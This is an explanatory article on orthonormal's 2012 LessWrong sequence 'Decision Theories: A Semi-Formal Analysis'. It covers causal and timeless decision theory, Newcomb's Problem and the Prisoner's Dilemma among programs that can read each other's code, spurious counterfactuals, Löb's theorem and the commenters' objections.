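# "Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis", orthonormal's 2012 LessWrong sequence

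## The posts, the two puzzles and the tournament

A decision theory is a rule that takes an agent's knowledge and goals and returns an action. A chess program, for example, takes the position on the board and returns a move, with the goal of winning implicit in its code. The field that studies such rules is also called decision theory. "Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis", a 2012 sequence of posts, turns several rival decision theories into programs and works out how they fare in games where each program can read the other's source code. The author, who signs only as orthonormal, posted it on LessWrong, a community site about reasoning whose members had been arguing over decision theory for several years.

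The sequence opens with an informal introduction, *Decision Theories: A Less Wrong Primer* (2012). Three numbered parts followed within about a month. Over the summer, orthonormal discussed the main result with others in the field, and a gap in the proof was found. Part 3.5 reports the gap, and Part 3.75, posted eleven days later, reports the repair. The dates below come from LessWrong's topic pages *Decision theory* and *Timeless Decision Theory*, except the date for Part 3.5, which comes from the LessWrong archive.

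| Post | Date in 2012 | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| A Less Wrong Primer | 13 March | The standard theory and its troubles, informally |
| Part I: The Problem with Naive Decision Theory | 24 March | The tournament, and a first program that fails |
| Part II: Causal Decision Theory and Substitution | 6 April | Programs for the standard theory and for a clique |
| Part III: Formalizing Timeless Decision Theory | 14 April | The main result, as first announced |
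| Part 3.5: Halt, Melt and Catch Fire | 26 August | The gap in the proof |
| Part 3.75: Hang On, I Think This Works After All | 6 September | The repaired program, Masquerade |

### Causal decision theory and its two puzzles

The standard theory is causal decision theory (CDT), which starts from expected utility. Each outcome gets a number that measures how much the agent prefers it. The agent weights these numbers by their probabilities and takes the action with the highest total, so an even chance of 0 or 10 is worth the same as a certain 5. When other agents are involved, the outcome also depends on their choices. CDT assumes independence, meaning that the agent chooses as if its decision had no bearing on what others simultaneously decide or have already predicted.

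A reader objected in a comment on the Primer that this gets the definition wrong. The reader argued that CDT has no special place for "other agents" and differs from its rivals in how it understands the probability of a consequence given an action. This difference matters even for a single agent, as in the Smoking Lesion, where an inherited defect causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, but smoking itself does no harm. Evidential decision theory, the usual counterpart to CDT, treats one's own action as evidence about the world and so advises against smoking, while CDT gives no reason to abstain. The reader has a point about the definition, but both descriptions of CDT lead to the same choices in the sequence's two-player games.

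The Prisoner's Dilemma is the better known of the two puzzles. Suppose X is a writer and Y an illustrator who have settled on a compromise for a scene they see very differently. Each can keep to the compromise (cooperate) or secretly pull the scene their own way (defect). If both defect, the result is a muddle. The Primer puts these numbers on the outcomes, X's payoff first:

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
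|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| **X defects** | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if each player likes defecting against a cooperator best, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and cooperating against a defector least.

A CDT agent in X's place treats Y's choice as fixed. If Y cooperates, X gets 70 by defecting instead of 50; if Y defects, X gets 30 instead of 10. Defecting gains X 20 either way (it *dominates* cooperation), so X defects. It does so even against an exact copy of itself, when it could prove that both will make the same choice, so each will get either 50 or 30. A rule that cooperates with agents using the same rule and defects against everyone else already does better than CDT here.

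In Newcomb's Problem, the other party is Omega, an honest alien that can accurately predict what X would do. Omega presents X with two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that X would take it alone, and nothing if Omega predicted that X would take both. The contents are already fixed when X chooses. A CDT agent reasons as before that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, whatever the opaque box holds, so it takes both. Omega foresees this, so the agent leaves with $1,000, while an agent that takes only the opaque box leaves with $1,000,000.

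Anyone can devise a problem that punishes a sensible agent and rewards a fool. The Primer argues that this one is fair because Omega's payment depends only on which action X would take, not on the reasoning behind it. The problem also doesn't require perfect prediction. If Omega is right 90% of the time, those who take one box average $900,000 and those who take both average $101,000.

orthonormal adds an argument that ought to trouble a defender of CDT more. A CDT agent does accept that its present choice can affect other agents' later choices, and rewriting one's own decision rule is a choice. An agent that expected to meet such problems, and could modify itself, would therefore abandon CDT. It would do so only halfway, though: the new rule would take account of decisions that others make after the rewriting and ignore any link to earlier ones.

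### Criteria and candidates for a better theory

The Primer sets five criteria for a replacement.

1. It must allow at least as exact a formal statement as CDT does.
2. Its answers must be at least as good as CDT's. In particular it must get one-player games right, and in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss it must do at least as well as the standard solution against a competent opponent.
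3. It must beat CDT in the Prisoner's Dilemma: reach mutual cooperation with some agents that CDT ends up in mutual defection with, never cooperate with a partner who defects, and (orthonormal says "arguably") defect against a partner who would cooperate regardless.
4. It must take one box in Newcomb's Problem.
5. It must be reasonably simple, without a pile of special rules.

Much of the sequence's difficulty comes from the fifth. A programmer can easily patch CDT with the instruction "cooperate with copies of yourself". Part II contains such a program, a CliqueBot. But the patch doesn't help with the next unfamiliar game.

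Three candidates seemed to orthonormal to meet all five. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if its decision also fixes other agents' correct predictions of it. Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), in which Wei Dai asked what output an algorithm should choose when it has its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and perceptions. The Primer describes UDT as picking the decision that would be the best policy, on average, for all possible versions of the agent. It describes ambient decision theory (ADT) as predicting the effects of different decisions by a kind of diagonalization, a self-referential construction that keeps the final decision from upsetting the prediction. A commenter clarified that ADT counts only the consequences of a decision that it can prove, whereas UDT relies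 on an unspecified "math intuition module" to assign them probabilities.

UDT and TDT recommend different actions in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for a small sum. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent a large sum, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. A TDT agent that sees tails takes the result as given and refuses to pay. A UDT agent pays, because the policy of paying is profitable across both possible results. This failure of TDT is a reason given on LessWrong for preferring UDT.

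In *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis, Part I* (2012), orthonormal promised nearly explicit programs for causal (CDT), timeless (TDT), ambient and updateless (UDT) decision theory, and a closing set of links to recent research. Of these programs, only the causal and timeless ones appeared. The sequence discusses UDT only in scattered remarks. Each new theory was meant to do better than the last in some games and worse in none, but a note to Part II makes UDT an exception because it accepts worse results in some rounds for a better average. When a reader asked in the comments on Part II about a game in which one player can give up 1 point so that the other gains 2, orthonormal answered that CDT and TDT would refuse, but that in some circumstances UDT would make the sacrifice for another UDT agent. A coin toss for the two roles would be such a circumstance, because a policy of sacrifice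 then yields half a point on average, while refusal yields nothing. Part II announced a game for Part III that begins with a coin toss for the players' positions, but Part III has no such game.

Part III notes that TDT leaves bargaining underspecified and falls short of common sense in one notable problem, then ends by announcing a Part IV. No Part IV seems to have appeared. Parts 3.5 and 3.75 came next, followed on 7 June 2013 by a post by orthonormal that LessWrong lists as "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma".

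### The rules of the tournament

For the technical parts orthonormal moves the whole dispute into an artificial setting. The reader is to imagine being a programmer who enters a program, X, in a tournament. X meets other programs one at a time. Call the current opponent Y, the game they play G, and the expected payoffs to the programmers of X and Y, U and V. Part I lays down these rules:

- The programmer does not know in advance which games will come up. In each, X and Y separately choose among several options. Each has its own source of random numbers, so a program may mix its options at random.
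- U and V depend only on what the two programs output.
- X and Y can both read the source code of X, of Y and of G.
- Programs carry no memory from one round to the next and cannot alter their own code. Every game is thus a one-shot game, with no reputation to protect and no revenge to fear.
- Some opponents are test cases, such as a program that always cooperates, or a version of Newcomb's predictor.
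- Exact copies of X may take part. Their winnings do not go to X's programmer, and X has no means of telling whether it is the original or a copy.
- Prizes are plentiful and rounds are many, so the programmer should aim for the highest expected payoff per round and has no interest in making others lose.

The tournament setting avoids several philosophical questions. Both programs have the three pieces of code, which are all the relevant facts, whereas an agent in the real world cannot be sure that its perceptions and memories match the facts. The predictor is an opponent that reads X's code, in a game whose payoffs reward it for matching X's choice, so there is no need to explain how Omega foretells a choice. "An agent like me" becomes a checkable statement about two programs. And since payoffs depend only on outputs, the tournament excludes as unfair any opponent that rewards X for being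 stupid (for example, by giving X its best result only if X is provably a CDT program).

One commenter on Part I objected that two programs that read each other's code are no longer playing the Prisoner's Dilemma but some "Meta-Dilemma" with the same payoffs, because how a player decides should lie outside the game. The game is certainly different from the textbook one, and orthonormal came close to granting this in Part III, where the better results depend on players having more information than the original puzzle allows. Nothing proved in the tournament therefore carries over to players who have no insight into each other. The tournament can still settle whether such insight is enough for cooperation without contracts, messages or repeated play.

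### The logical tools

A **Nash equilibrium** is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is one, because a player who switches to cooperation while the other still defects drops from 30 to 10. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each throw a third of the time. Every game in the tournament has at least one equilibrium, and orthonormal uses an equilibrium strategy as the fallback when a program can't find a better one. This fallback is cautious and sometimes misses wins, since against a program that always throws Rock it wins only a third of the rounds, while Paper wins all of them.

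To exploit such an opponent, X has to determine from Y's code what Y will do. It does this with its **inference module**, which tries to prove statements about code and returns true, false or unknown. The module never returns a wrong answer. An automated theorem prover that stops after a fixed time would work. If Y's only instruction is to return Rock, the prover can easily prove that Y will return Rock.

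An inference module cannot always succeed, as the **halting problem** shows. No program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, another program could submit its own code to the checker and do the opposite of what it predicts, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong either way. An opponent can likewise run the inference module on its own code and do the opposite of the prediction, so the module's only safe answer is "unknown". The problem can also arise when neither program is designed to cause it, since X may be trying to deduce Y's output while Y is trying to deduce X's.

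Such tricks require a program to have its own code, which it can get by **quining**, a technique named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. This English instruction shows how it works: *Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows it writes out the instruction itself. G uses quining to pass its own code to X and Y.

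In the last posts, orthonormal uses **Peano arithmetic**, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction, for proofs about programs. Gödel numbering encodes every program and every proof as a number, so "Y cooperates with X" becomes a statement about numbers, which Peano arithmetic may or may not prove.

Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems limit what a formal system can prove. They apply to any system that is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation), contains enough arithmetic, and has axioms a program could list. The **first theorem** is that every such system has some statement it can neither prove nor refute. Gödel built a sentence that amounts to "this system does not prove this sentence". A proof of it would make it false, so a consistent system cannot prove it, and the sentence is therefore true. The **second theorem**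 is that no such system can prove its own consistency. A program that reasons in Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove, in Peano arithmetic, that its search will never find a proof of something false, which is why the proof in Part III failed.

**Löb's theorem** is the least familiar of these results, and cooperation in the sequence depends on it. By the theorem, if a system proves □S → S, where □S means "S is provable", then it also proves S. The statement □S → S expresses trust in the system's proofs of S, but a system can prove it only for statements it proves anyway. If S is "0 = 1", proving □S → S amounts to proving the system's own consistency, so a system that did this would also prove 0 = 1.

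The theorem also has a constructive use. FairBot is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, each program's cooperation depends on the other's, so it isn't obvious that either will cooperate. Let S be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. If S is provable, then FairBot, given a long enough search, finds the proof and cooperates, which makes S true. This argument proves "if S is provable, then S". By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, so both copies find the proof and cooperate.

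## Naive, causal and cliquish programs

### The naive program

X has the code of both players and of the game, so the obvious design is to ask the inference module what each action would pay. orthonormal calls this naive decision theory. The program has three steps:

1. For each available action, try to prove a statement of the form "if X outputs this action, then U is such-and-such".
2. If this succeeds for every action, output the one with the highest payoff.
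3. If it fails for any action, play a Nash equilibrium strategy.

This design was an early candidate for updateless decision theory, until Benja Fallenstein pointed out a flaw. It looks safe because the inference module never returns a falsehood and the fallback is cautious.

*Decision Theories*, Part I shows the flaw in a game with one player, where action a pays $1 and action b pays $10. X ought to prove "if X outputs a, then U = 1" and "if X outputs b, then U = 10", and then output b. But another sequence is just as consistent:

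1. Prove "X outputs a".
2. Prove "if X outputs a, then U = 1".
3. Prove "if X outputs b, then U = 0".
4. Output a.

Every statement proved here is true. The final output makes the first one true, and the second follows from the game's code. The third is true, though it looks false, because X does not output b, and in logic an if-then statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. "If X outputs b, then U = 1,000,000" would be equally true. A statement that is true only because the agent does not take the action is called a **spurious counterfactual**. X can prove one only about an action it does not take, so the 1 it proves for its actual action is correct. X compares that 1 with the meaningless 0 for b and picks the 1, which makes the whole sequence correct.

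As orthonormal explained to one reader, X proves the if-then statement by proving that its first half, "X outputs b", is false. Another reader objected that a prover that has assumed "X outputs b" could not also prove "X outputs a" unless its axioms were contradictory, but X never adopts "X outputs b" as an axiom. A third commenter noticed the same pattern in an argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. A CDT agent that knows it is a CDT agent, and knows that Omega knows this too, can prove that the opaque box is empty. It then takes both boxes, because taking only the opaque box would leave it with nothing.

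The bad sequence is consistent, but that does not show that any program would produce it, because X still needs some way to prove "X outputs a" before it has decided. Vladimir Nesov pressed this point in the comments, and orthonormal conceded that the danger was speculative, though it stopped being so a day after Part I appeared.

### How a valid proof can trick an agent

The proof came from Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent, A, in a world that pays 5 if A outputs 1 and 10 if it outputs anything else. A relies on a separate program, Q, to search for proofs. A takes an action if Q supplies a valid proof that the action pays a certain amount and that, if A does not take it, the payoff is no higher.

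Let S be the statement "if A outputs 1, the payoff is 5, and if A does not output 1, the payoff is at most 5". Q goes through all possible proofs, ignores everything except a proof of S, and hands that proof to A. The argument then runs as follows:

- Suppose S is provable. Q eventually finds the proof and passes it on.
- A checks the proof, finds it valid and outputs 1.
- The payoff is 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because A did output 1.
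- So if S is provable, S is true. The proof system can establish this from the code of A, Q and the world.
- By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

Q therefore finds its proof, and A gets 5 when it could have gotten 10. Two copies of FairBot cooperate by the same kind of reasoning.

Q can lead an agent to a bad action even though it never supplies an invalid proof. Nesov observed that Q differs from an ordinary proof search only in rejecting the natural proofs, and that this is enough to make the spurious one come true.

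Such a module could also arise by accident. cousin_it imagines adding a long computation to the branch of the world program that returns 10. The natural proof then has to go through that computation, which the spurious proof can skip. If a programmer sensibly told the module to start with actions likely to have short proofs, it might find the spurious proof first.

### Attempted repairs

Part I considers three quick fixes. The first forbids X from deducing "X outputs a" as a step. This fails because a statement can refer to X indirectly, through Gödel numbering. X could prove something that looks like harmless arithmetic but amounts to a statement about its own output, and no program can recognise every numbering of its own inference module.

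Another idea is to rely on the genuine counterfactuals having simpler proofs, so that X finds them first. cousin_it's Q already shows that a valid module need not work this way. The commenter gRR then looked for a game that would trap a program whose module searches proofs in order of length and acts on the first suitable one.

gRR's game itself searches, up to some very large length, for a proof that the program outputs 1. It uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If it finds such a proof, it pays 5 for action 1 and nothing for anything else. Otherwise it pays 10 for action 2 and nothing for anything else. A program that simply output 2 would collect 10, because there would be no proof that it outputs 1. gRR argues that the searching program gets only 5. If the game can prove that the program outputs 1, then 1 really is the best action, so the program finds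 a proof of this and outputs 1. By Löb's theorem, the game can therefore prove it.

Part I treats this result as proved, but one of the argument's eleven steps is doubtful. gRR infers that if 1 is the best action in the required sense, no other action can be. cousin_it replied with the case of a program that outputs 2 and gets 0, where the if-then statements hold for both actions. The objection is logically correct, so the step needs a justification based on the details of gRR's two programs, and gRR did not give one in the thread.

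The remaining fix in Part I has X prove statements about the opponent ("if X outputs this, then Y outputs that") and look up the payoffs afterwards. orthonormal could not see how an opponent would exploit this version in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But someone must give X a correct payoff table, since it cannot safely deduce one from the game's code. X can also still harm itself. Suppose it plays a copy of itself and proves that both will defect. "If X cooperates, Y defects" is then true, so X looks up a payoff of 10 for cooperating and 30 for defecting. It defects, and so does the copy. X could take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem for the same reason.

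Readers proposed other repairs, including giving the agent a tiny chance of changing its mind so that it could never prove what it will do. cousin_it objected using Newcomb's Problem, where the agent in effect appears twice, once choosing and once inside Omega's prediction. If both copies use the same source of randomness, the agent already knows from the problem statement where its copies are. If they use separate sources, the randomness doesn't help the agent work out how the prediction depends on its choice.

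A more promising remedy, which a commenter credited to Nesov, is called "playing chicken with the inconsistency". If X ever proves that it will not take an action, it immediately takes that action. In the $1 and $10 game, a proof of "X outputs a" would make X output b. The proof system could then also prove "X outputs b" by tracing the program's run, so it would be inconsistent. If the system is consistent, then, X never finds the first proof and the bad sequence cannot start. One reader found the rule alarming: a president who proved that he would not press the nuclear button would immediately press it. Nesov answered that the rule keeps the agent from ever reaching such a proof, but this holds only if the axioms are consistent, as the reader pointed out.

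Later work suggests that the chicken rule does not solve the problem. Benson-Tilsen (2014) was still proving results about how proof-searching agents behave when they know too much about themselves. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a game that pays 5 for action 2 and, for action 1, pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that this pays 10. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 ought to be worth 10, yet Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent outputs 1, the payoff is 0". It cannot prove that the agent will not output 1, so the chicken rule would never be triggered. No general account of which counterfactuals are genuine seems to have been accepted since.

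### The causal program

orthonormal's own way out is to base X's choice only on deductions that do not depend on X's output. The first application is to the payoff table. For each pair of actions, X takes the code of G, replaces "output of X" with one action and "output of Y" with the other, and works out what the game pays. In the $1 and $10 game, X puts b where its own output would go and gets 10. The calculation no longer mentions X, so a proof that X will output a has no bearing on it.

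The causal program then runs as follows:

1. Work out the payoff table by substitution.
2. Try to deduce what Y will output, given that Y can read X's code.
3. If this succeeds, output the action that pays X most against it.
4. If it fails, play a default Nash equilibrium strategy.

Some circularity remains, because Y may base its output on X's code, but this does no harm. The inference module is never wrong, so if X proves that Y will output a certain action, Y will, and the payoffs in the table stay the same whatever X then does. X may even have to work out what Y predicts about X, but it treats that prediction as if it were about an unrelated program. X holds Y's output fixed when comparing its own actions, which is how the code implements CDT's independence assumption.

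In the comments on the *Decision Theories* primer, orthonormal told Sniffnoy, who had objected to the primer's definition of CDT, that CDT is a class of theories. Some treat another agent as an uncertain part of the environment, and others treat it as a pure unknown that calls for a Nash equilibrium. The two kinds should agree when the agents can predict each other well. When the agents cannot, the first kind relies on a guess about the other agent's behaviour, and its choice may not belong to any equilibrium. The causal program combines the two by treating Y as part of the environment when X can deduce Y's move and as an unknown when X cannot.

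The program, X, does well where CDT should. It plays optimally in zero-sum games, and against an opponent if it can deduce the opponent's output and that output does not depend on X's code. orthonormal also states a general guarantee against exploitation. Either X gets at least its payoff in the Nash equilibrium that is worst for X, or its opponent Y gets no more than Y's payoff in that equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this makes X unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates while its opponent defects.

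For games in general the guarantee is too strong. Consider this one, with X's payoff first:

| | Y plays left | Y plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **X plays top** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **X plays bottom** | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |

Left is better for Y whatever X does, so the only equilibrium is top and left, where each gets 2. Now suppose Y is a program that always plays right. X deduces this and plays bottom, which gives X 1 instead of 0 and gives Y more than 2. Y's programmer has exploited X's readiness to adapt by committing to a move that looks foolish.

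orthonormal mentions a more stubborn variant that departs from its default equilibrium only when it can get more by doing so. This version would play top here and leave Y with 1. Stubbornness has its own cost, though. Suppose a game has one equilibrium that pays X 2 and another that pays it 1. The stubborn program holds out for 2, and against an opponent that always plays its part of the other equilibrium it gets nothing.

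When the causal program plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy, it finds that defecting is the best reply to whatever it deduces about the copy. If it deduces nothing, it still defects, because that is the only equilibrium strategy. Both copies therefore defect and get 30 each. The program also takes both boxes in Newcomb's Problem, because doing so dominates in the same way. It avoids spurious counterfactuals, but it behaves in exactly the way the Primer criticised.

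### The cliquish program

The quickest improvement is to add a rule that X cooperates if the payoff table is a Prisoner's Dilemma and Y's code is identical to X's. Otherwise, X does what the causal program does. orthonormal extends the rule to opponents whose code is different but provably equivalent.

The check must do more than prove that X's output will equal Y's, because a program that cooperates on that basis alone does worse than the causal program against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Against CooperateBot, the statement that the outputs are equal amounts to "X cooperates". If this statement is provable, X cooperates, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. X then gets 50 by cooperating with an opponent that would have cooperated anyway, while the causal program gets 70 by defecting.

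With the proper check, the cliquish program meets the first three of the Primer's criteria. It is stated exactly, it does as well as CDT outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, and within it reaches mutual cooperation with some opponents without ever cooperating with a defector. Another rule could make it take one box in Newcomb's Problem, which is the fourth criterion. It fails the fifth, simplicity without special rules. orthonormal grants that the exception for cliques is well justified but calls it ad hoc, because the exception gives no guidance on cases such as three-player games.

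The cliquish program also misses many opportunities to cooperate. According to orthonormal, several programs strictly improve on CDT and cooperate with one another, but differ over which third parties they cooperate with. Two programs that treat a third one differently are not equivalent, so no proof of equivalence exists. The cliquish program defects against all of them, and they have no reason to cooperate with it.

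The idea of a CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with copies of itself, is much older than the sequence. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues trace it to R. P. McAfee in 1984 and J. Howard in 1988, who each proposed a program that uses quining to compare its opponent's code with its own. In 1987, Ken Binmore had also modelled players as programs that exchange their Gödel numbers before the game, though he considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.

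In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz put the program into standard game theory by treating the choice of which code to submit as a game of its own. A Nash equilibrium of that larger game is a **program equilibrium**. Two CliqueBots form one, because CliqueBot defects against any other code, so a player facing it earns 50 by submitting the same code and at most 30 otherwise. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for such games. Roughly, this means players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold them down to. Later authors extended the approach, and in 2009 Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz found a way to support cooperation among many players that is safe even against coalitions of defectors. Three-player games are therefore less of an obstacle to these programs than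 orthonormal's remark suggests, although each new case takes a new construction.

The main weakness is that everyone has to agree on the code beforehand. Howard wrote the program in BASIC and McAfee wrote it as a formula of recursion theory, so the two versions would defect against each other, as LaVictoire and colleagues point out. The two also can't be proved equivalent, because Howard's program cooperates with a copy of itself and McAfee's defects against that copy. A programmer can add a list of other acceptable programs, but must think of each one in advance, and the other programmers must list that programmer's program too.

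## The timeless program and the gap in its proof

The cliquish program can cooperate only with its own equivalents. Part III, *Formalizing Timeless Decision Theory* (2012), looks for a general rule that makes cooperation possible without naming any partner in advance. The causal program substituted actions into the code of the game, but orthonormal now substitutes whole programs for X. The timeless program works out how Y would treat various simpler programs and copies the one that does best. Part III reaches the final version in three drafts.

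### Copying the best constant strategy

The simplest programs to test are those that always output the same action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma these are CooperateBot and DefectBot. The opening draft, which orthonormal calls "Not Quite Timeless Decision Theory", works like this:

1. For each action, deduce what Y would do against a program that always takes that action.
2. Work out what that program would earn against Y.
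3. Output the action of the program that earns most.

In Newcomb's Problem, Y is the predictor. Y can easily tell what a constant program will do, so X deduces that a program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000 and a program that always takes both gets $1,000. X therefore takes one box, and a good enough predictor foresees this and fills that box. Spurious counterfactuals cause no trouble here because X reasons about what Y would do against a different program, so it never has to suppose anything false about its own output.

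The draft still defects against its own copy. It defects against CooperateBot, since a constant defector earns 70 there and a constant cooperator earns 50. It also defects against DefectBot, earning 30 instead of 10. When X meets its copy, it therefore deduces that the copy would defect against both constant programs. Cooperating appears to earn 10 and defecting 30, so X defects, and so does the copy.

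A weak predictor causes a different problem. Suppose it can deduce what the constant programs will do but not what X will do, because X is more complicated. X deduces that the constant one-boxer gets the million, so it takes one box. But the predictor left that box empty because it couldn't deduce X's choice, so X gets nothing, while a CDT agent would have got $1,000.

### The sanity check

The weak predictor exposes an unjustified assumption that Y will treat X the same way it treats the program X is copying. The next draft therefore adds a step that orthonormal calls a **sanity check**. Before acting, X tries to prove that Y's actual move against X will give X at least as much as the chosen program earned. If X finds a proof, it copies that program; otherwise, it plays its default Nash equilibrium strategy.

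With the check in place, X takes one box only if it can prove that the predictor can foresee this choice. Otherwise it takes both and keeps the $1,000. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the check makes X unexploitable, because X cooperates only after proving that it will earn at least as much as the copied program did. The check doesn't change the match between two copies of X, where both still test only constant programs, find that defecting earns more, and defect.

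### Testing conditional strategies

In the final draft, X tests a wider range of programs, one for each function *f* that assigns one of X's actions to each of Y's actions. The program for *f* tries to deduce what Y will do against it and, if it deduces y, outputs *f*(y). If X has n actions and Y has m, there are nᵐ such functions, which gives 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 27 in Rock, Paper, Scissors. The programs include the constant ones and Newcomb's predictor, which matches its move to the move it predicts. X finds the program that earns most against Y, runs the sanity check on it, and copies its output if the check succeeds.

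Suppose Y is also a timeless program. On the payoffs in the *Decision Theories* primer, the four functions earn X the following:

| If Y cooperates | If Y defects | Name | Y's move against it | X's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | CooperateBot | defects | 10 |
| defect | defect | DefectBot | defects | 30 |
| cooperate | defect | conditional cooperator | cooperates | 50 |
| defect | cooperate | contrarian | defects | 10 |

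Y chooses each move by running the same kind of test on the other program. It can easily prove that CooperateBot will cooperate whatever Y does, so it defects and gets 70. Against DefectBot, Y can get at most 30, which it gets by defecting. Against the conditional cooperator, Y gets 50 by cooperating and 30 by defecting, so it cooperates, for the same reason that it takes one box when facing a predictor. The contrarian cooperates when it predicts that Y will defect, so Y defects and gets 70.

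The conditional cooperator therefore wins with 50. A function could earn 70 only if Y cooperated with a program that defects against it, which Y's sanity check should prevent. Part III treats this as clear, but the proof later broke down at this step.

### The argument for mutual cooperation

Both programs have now picked the conditional cooperator, and each must run its sanity check. Let S be the statement that Y cooperates with X, and T the statement that X cooperates with Y. X has to prove S, and Y has to prove T. Löb's theorem resolves this circularity.

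1. Suppose S is provable.
2. X finds the proof, so its sanity check succeeds and it cooperates. This makes T true.
3. Y proves T, so its own check succeeds and it cooperates. This makes S true.
4. So if S is provable, S is true, and the proof system can establish this from the two programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. X finds the proof, and both cooperate.

A commenter objected to the third step. The supposition makes T true, but Y acts only on what it can prove, and a true statement need not be provable. orthonormal answered that the argument is valid. The missing step is that a proof is a finite object that a program can check. If S has a proof, the system can also prove that X will find it and cooperate, and this is a proof of T.

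Vladimir Nesov supplied a footnote explaining that X needs a rule for when to stop searching, because no program can always tell whether a statement has a proof. X could consult an oracle, an imaginary device that settles every question of provability, but then the players would no longer be programs. X could also search forever, which would leave it unable to act in many situations. The workable option is to calculate how long the shortest proof of S can be and set the search limit above that.

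The resulting program meets the sequence's criteria for a better theory. It gets one-player games right because the best constant action is among the programs it tests, and orthonormal says that it solves zero-sum games for the same reasons as the causal program. It takes one box whenever the predictor is powerful enough, and it cooperates with its copy without a special rule for copies. orthonormal also recalls Yudkowsky's description of TDT as cooperating exactly when the opponent would take one box with the TDT agent as Omega. The program fits this description, since it looks for an opponent that cooperates with a conditional cooperator.

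orthonormal reads each function as a deal: "if I deduce that you are doing this, I'll do that". X looks through the deals that Y would accept and offers the one that is best for X. A successful sanity check counts as Y's acceptance, and X then keeps its side. Some deals pay both players more than any Nash equilibrium, which is how the program can outdo CDT. The programs exchange no messages and sign no contract, because each can predict how the other will respond.

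### Objections to the "huge success"

Part III presents this result under the heading "TDT: HUGE SUCCESS". Douglas Hofstadter held that rational players ought to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an idea he called **superrationality**, but he had found no firm theory to support it. orthonormal thought TDT supplied one, at least for agents who know they can predict each other. The post even suggests, without evidence, that spies in Washington and Moscow gave both governments enough insight into each other to reason this way, and that this may have averted nuclear war. The two governments also dealt with each other for decades, which gives even CDT agents reasons for restraint.

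One reader replied that the real game is between the programmers. They know that their programs will run exactly as submitted, so submitting one is a binding commitment, and game theorists have long known that such commitments solve most of these dilemmas. The reader also asked how a real agent could be certain of another's strategy. A related comment pointed out that exchanging source code allows far more communication than players usually have, because each program could run a copy of the other and hold a whole conversation with it.

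The reply in the thread to the point about communication was that knowing each other's code can sometimes help agents coordinate when messages can't. In an example from the economist Robin Hanson, agents spreading through the universe may start to burn up shared resources. Because signals travel no faster than light, distant agents would learn of this too late to stop it, but agents who already understood each other's decision rules could still coordinate.

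The point about commitment is correct for cooperation itself, since Tennenholtz had already shown with program equilibria that submitted code can sustain it. But his players had to agree on the code beforehand, whereas the timeless program was supposed to cooperate with independently written programs. In the same answer, the commenter guessed that some game theorists would have thought it impossible to improve on CliqueBot in this way.

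Vaniver, another commenter, asked whether the result needs a new decision theory at all. The suggestion was to draw up a table of programs instead of actions and look for its Nash equilibria. With CooperateBot, DefectBot and CliqueBot as the choices, the payoffs are these, X's first:

| | Y submits CooperateBot | Y submits DefectBot | Y submits CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X submits CooperateBot** | 50, 50 | 10, 70 | 10, 70 |
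| **X submits DefectBot** | 70, 10 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| **X submits CliqueBot** | 70, 10 | 30, 30 | 50, 50 |

Two DefectBots are in equilibrium, and so are two CliqueBots, which do better. orthonormal first called this a good insight and agreed that a clever CDT agent could act like TDT by choosing among programs. orthonormal later retracted that comment as false, arguing that an agent that treats its output as separate from everything else, including other agents' predictions of it, would still prefer to output plain defection. Vaniver asked how that could be sensible when the opponent reads the agent's code. orthonormal replied, "That is what CDT is." Vaniver answered that the decision at issue is which code to write, and that this choice plainly affects what the opponent does.

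The two were talking about different choices, the programmer's and the program's. A programmer who reasons causally can see that the submitted code will influence the opponent, which is a good reason to submit something other than the causal program. Once submitted, the causal program ignores that influence and defects. Vaniver's argument therefore explains why a CDT agent might build a timeless program, much as the Primer had said that a CDT agent would rewrite itself.

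One commenter objected to the tournament itself, which gives the program a world already divided into the program itself, other agents and "dumb matter" (the game). The commenter thought this misguided because the real world has no such clean divisions, and said that a researcher who takes this approach should at least acknowledge the problem of recognising oneself and other agents. The commenter and orthonormal discussed it further by email, but the commenter did not think a very good answer came out of it.

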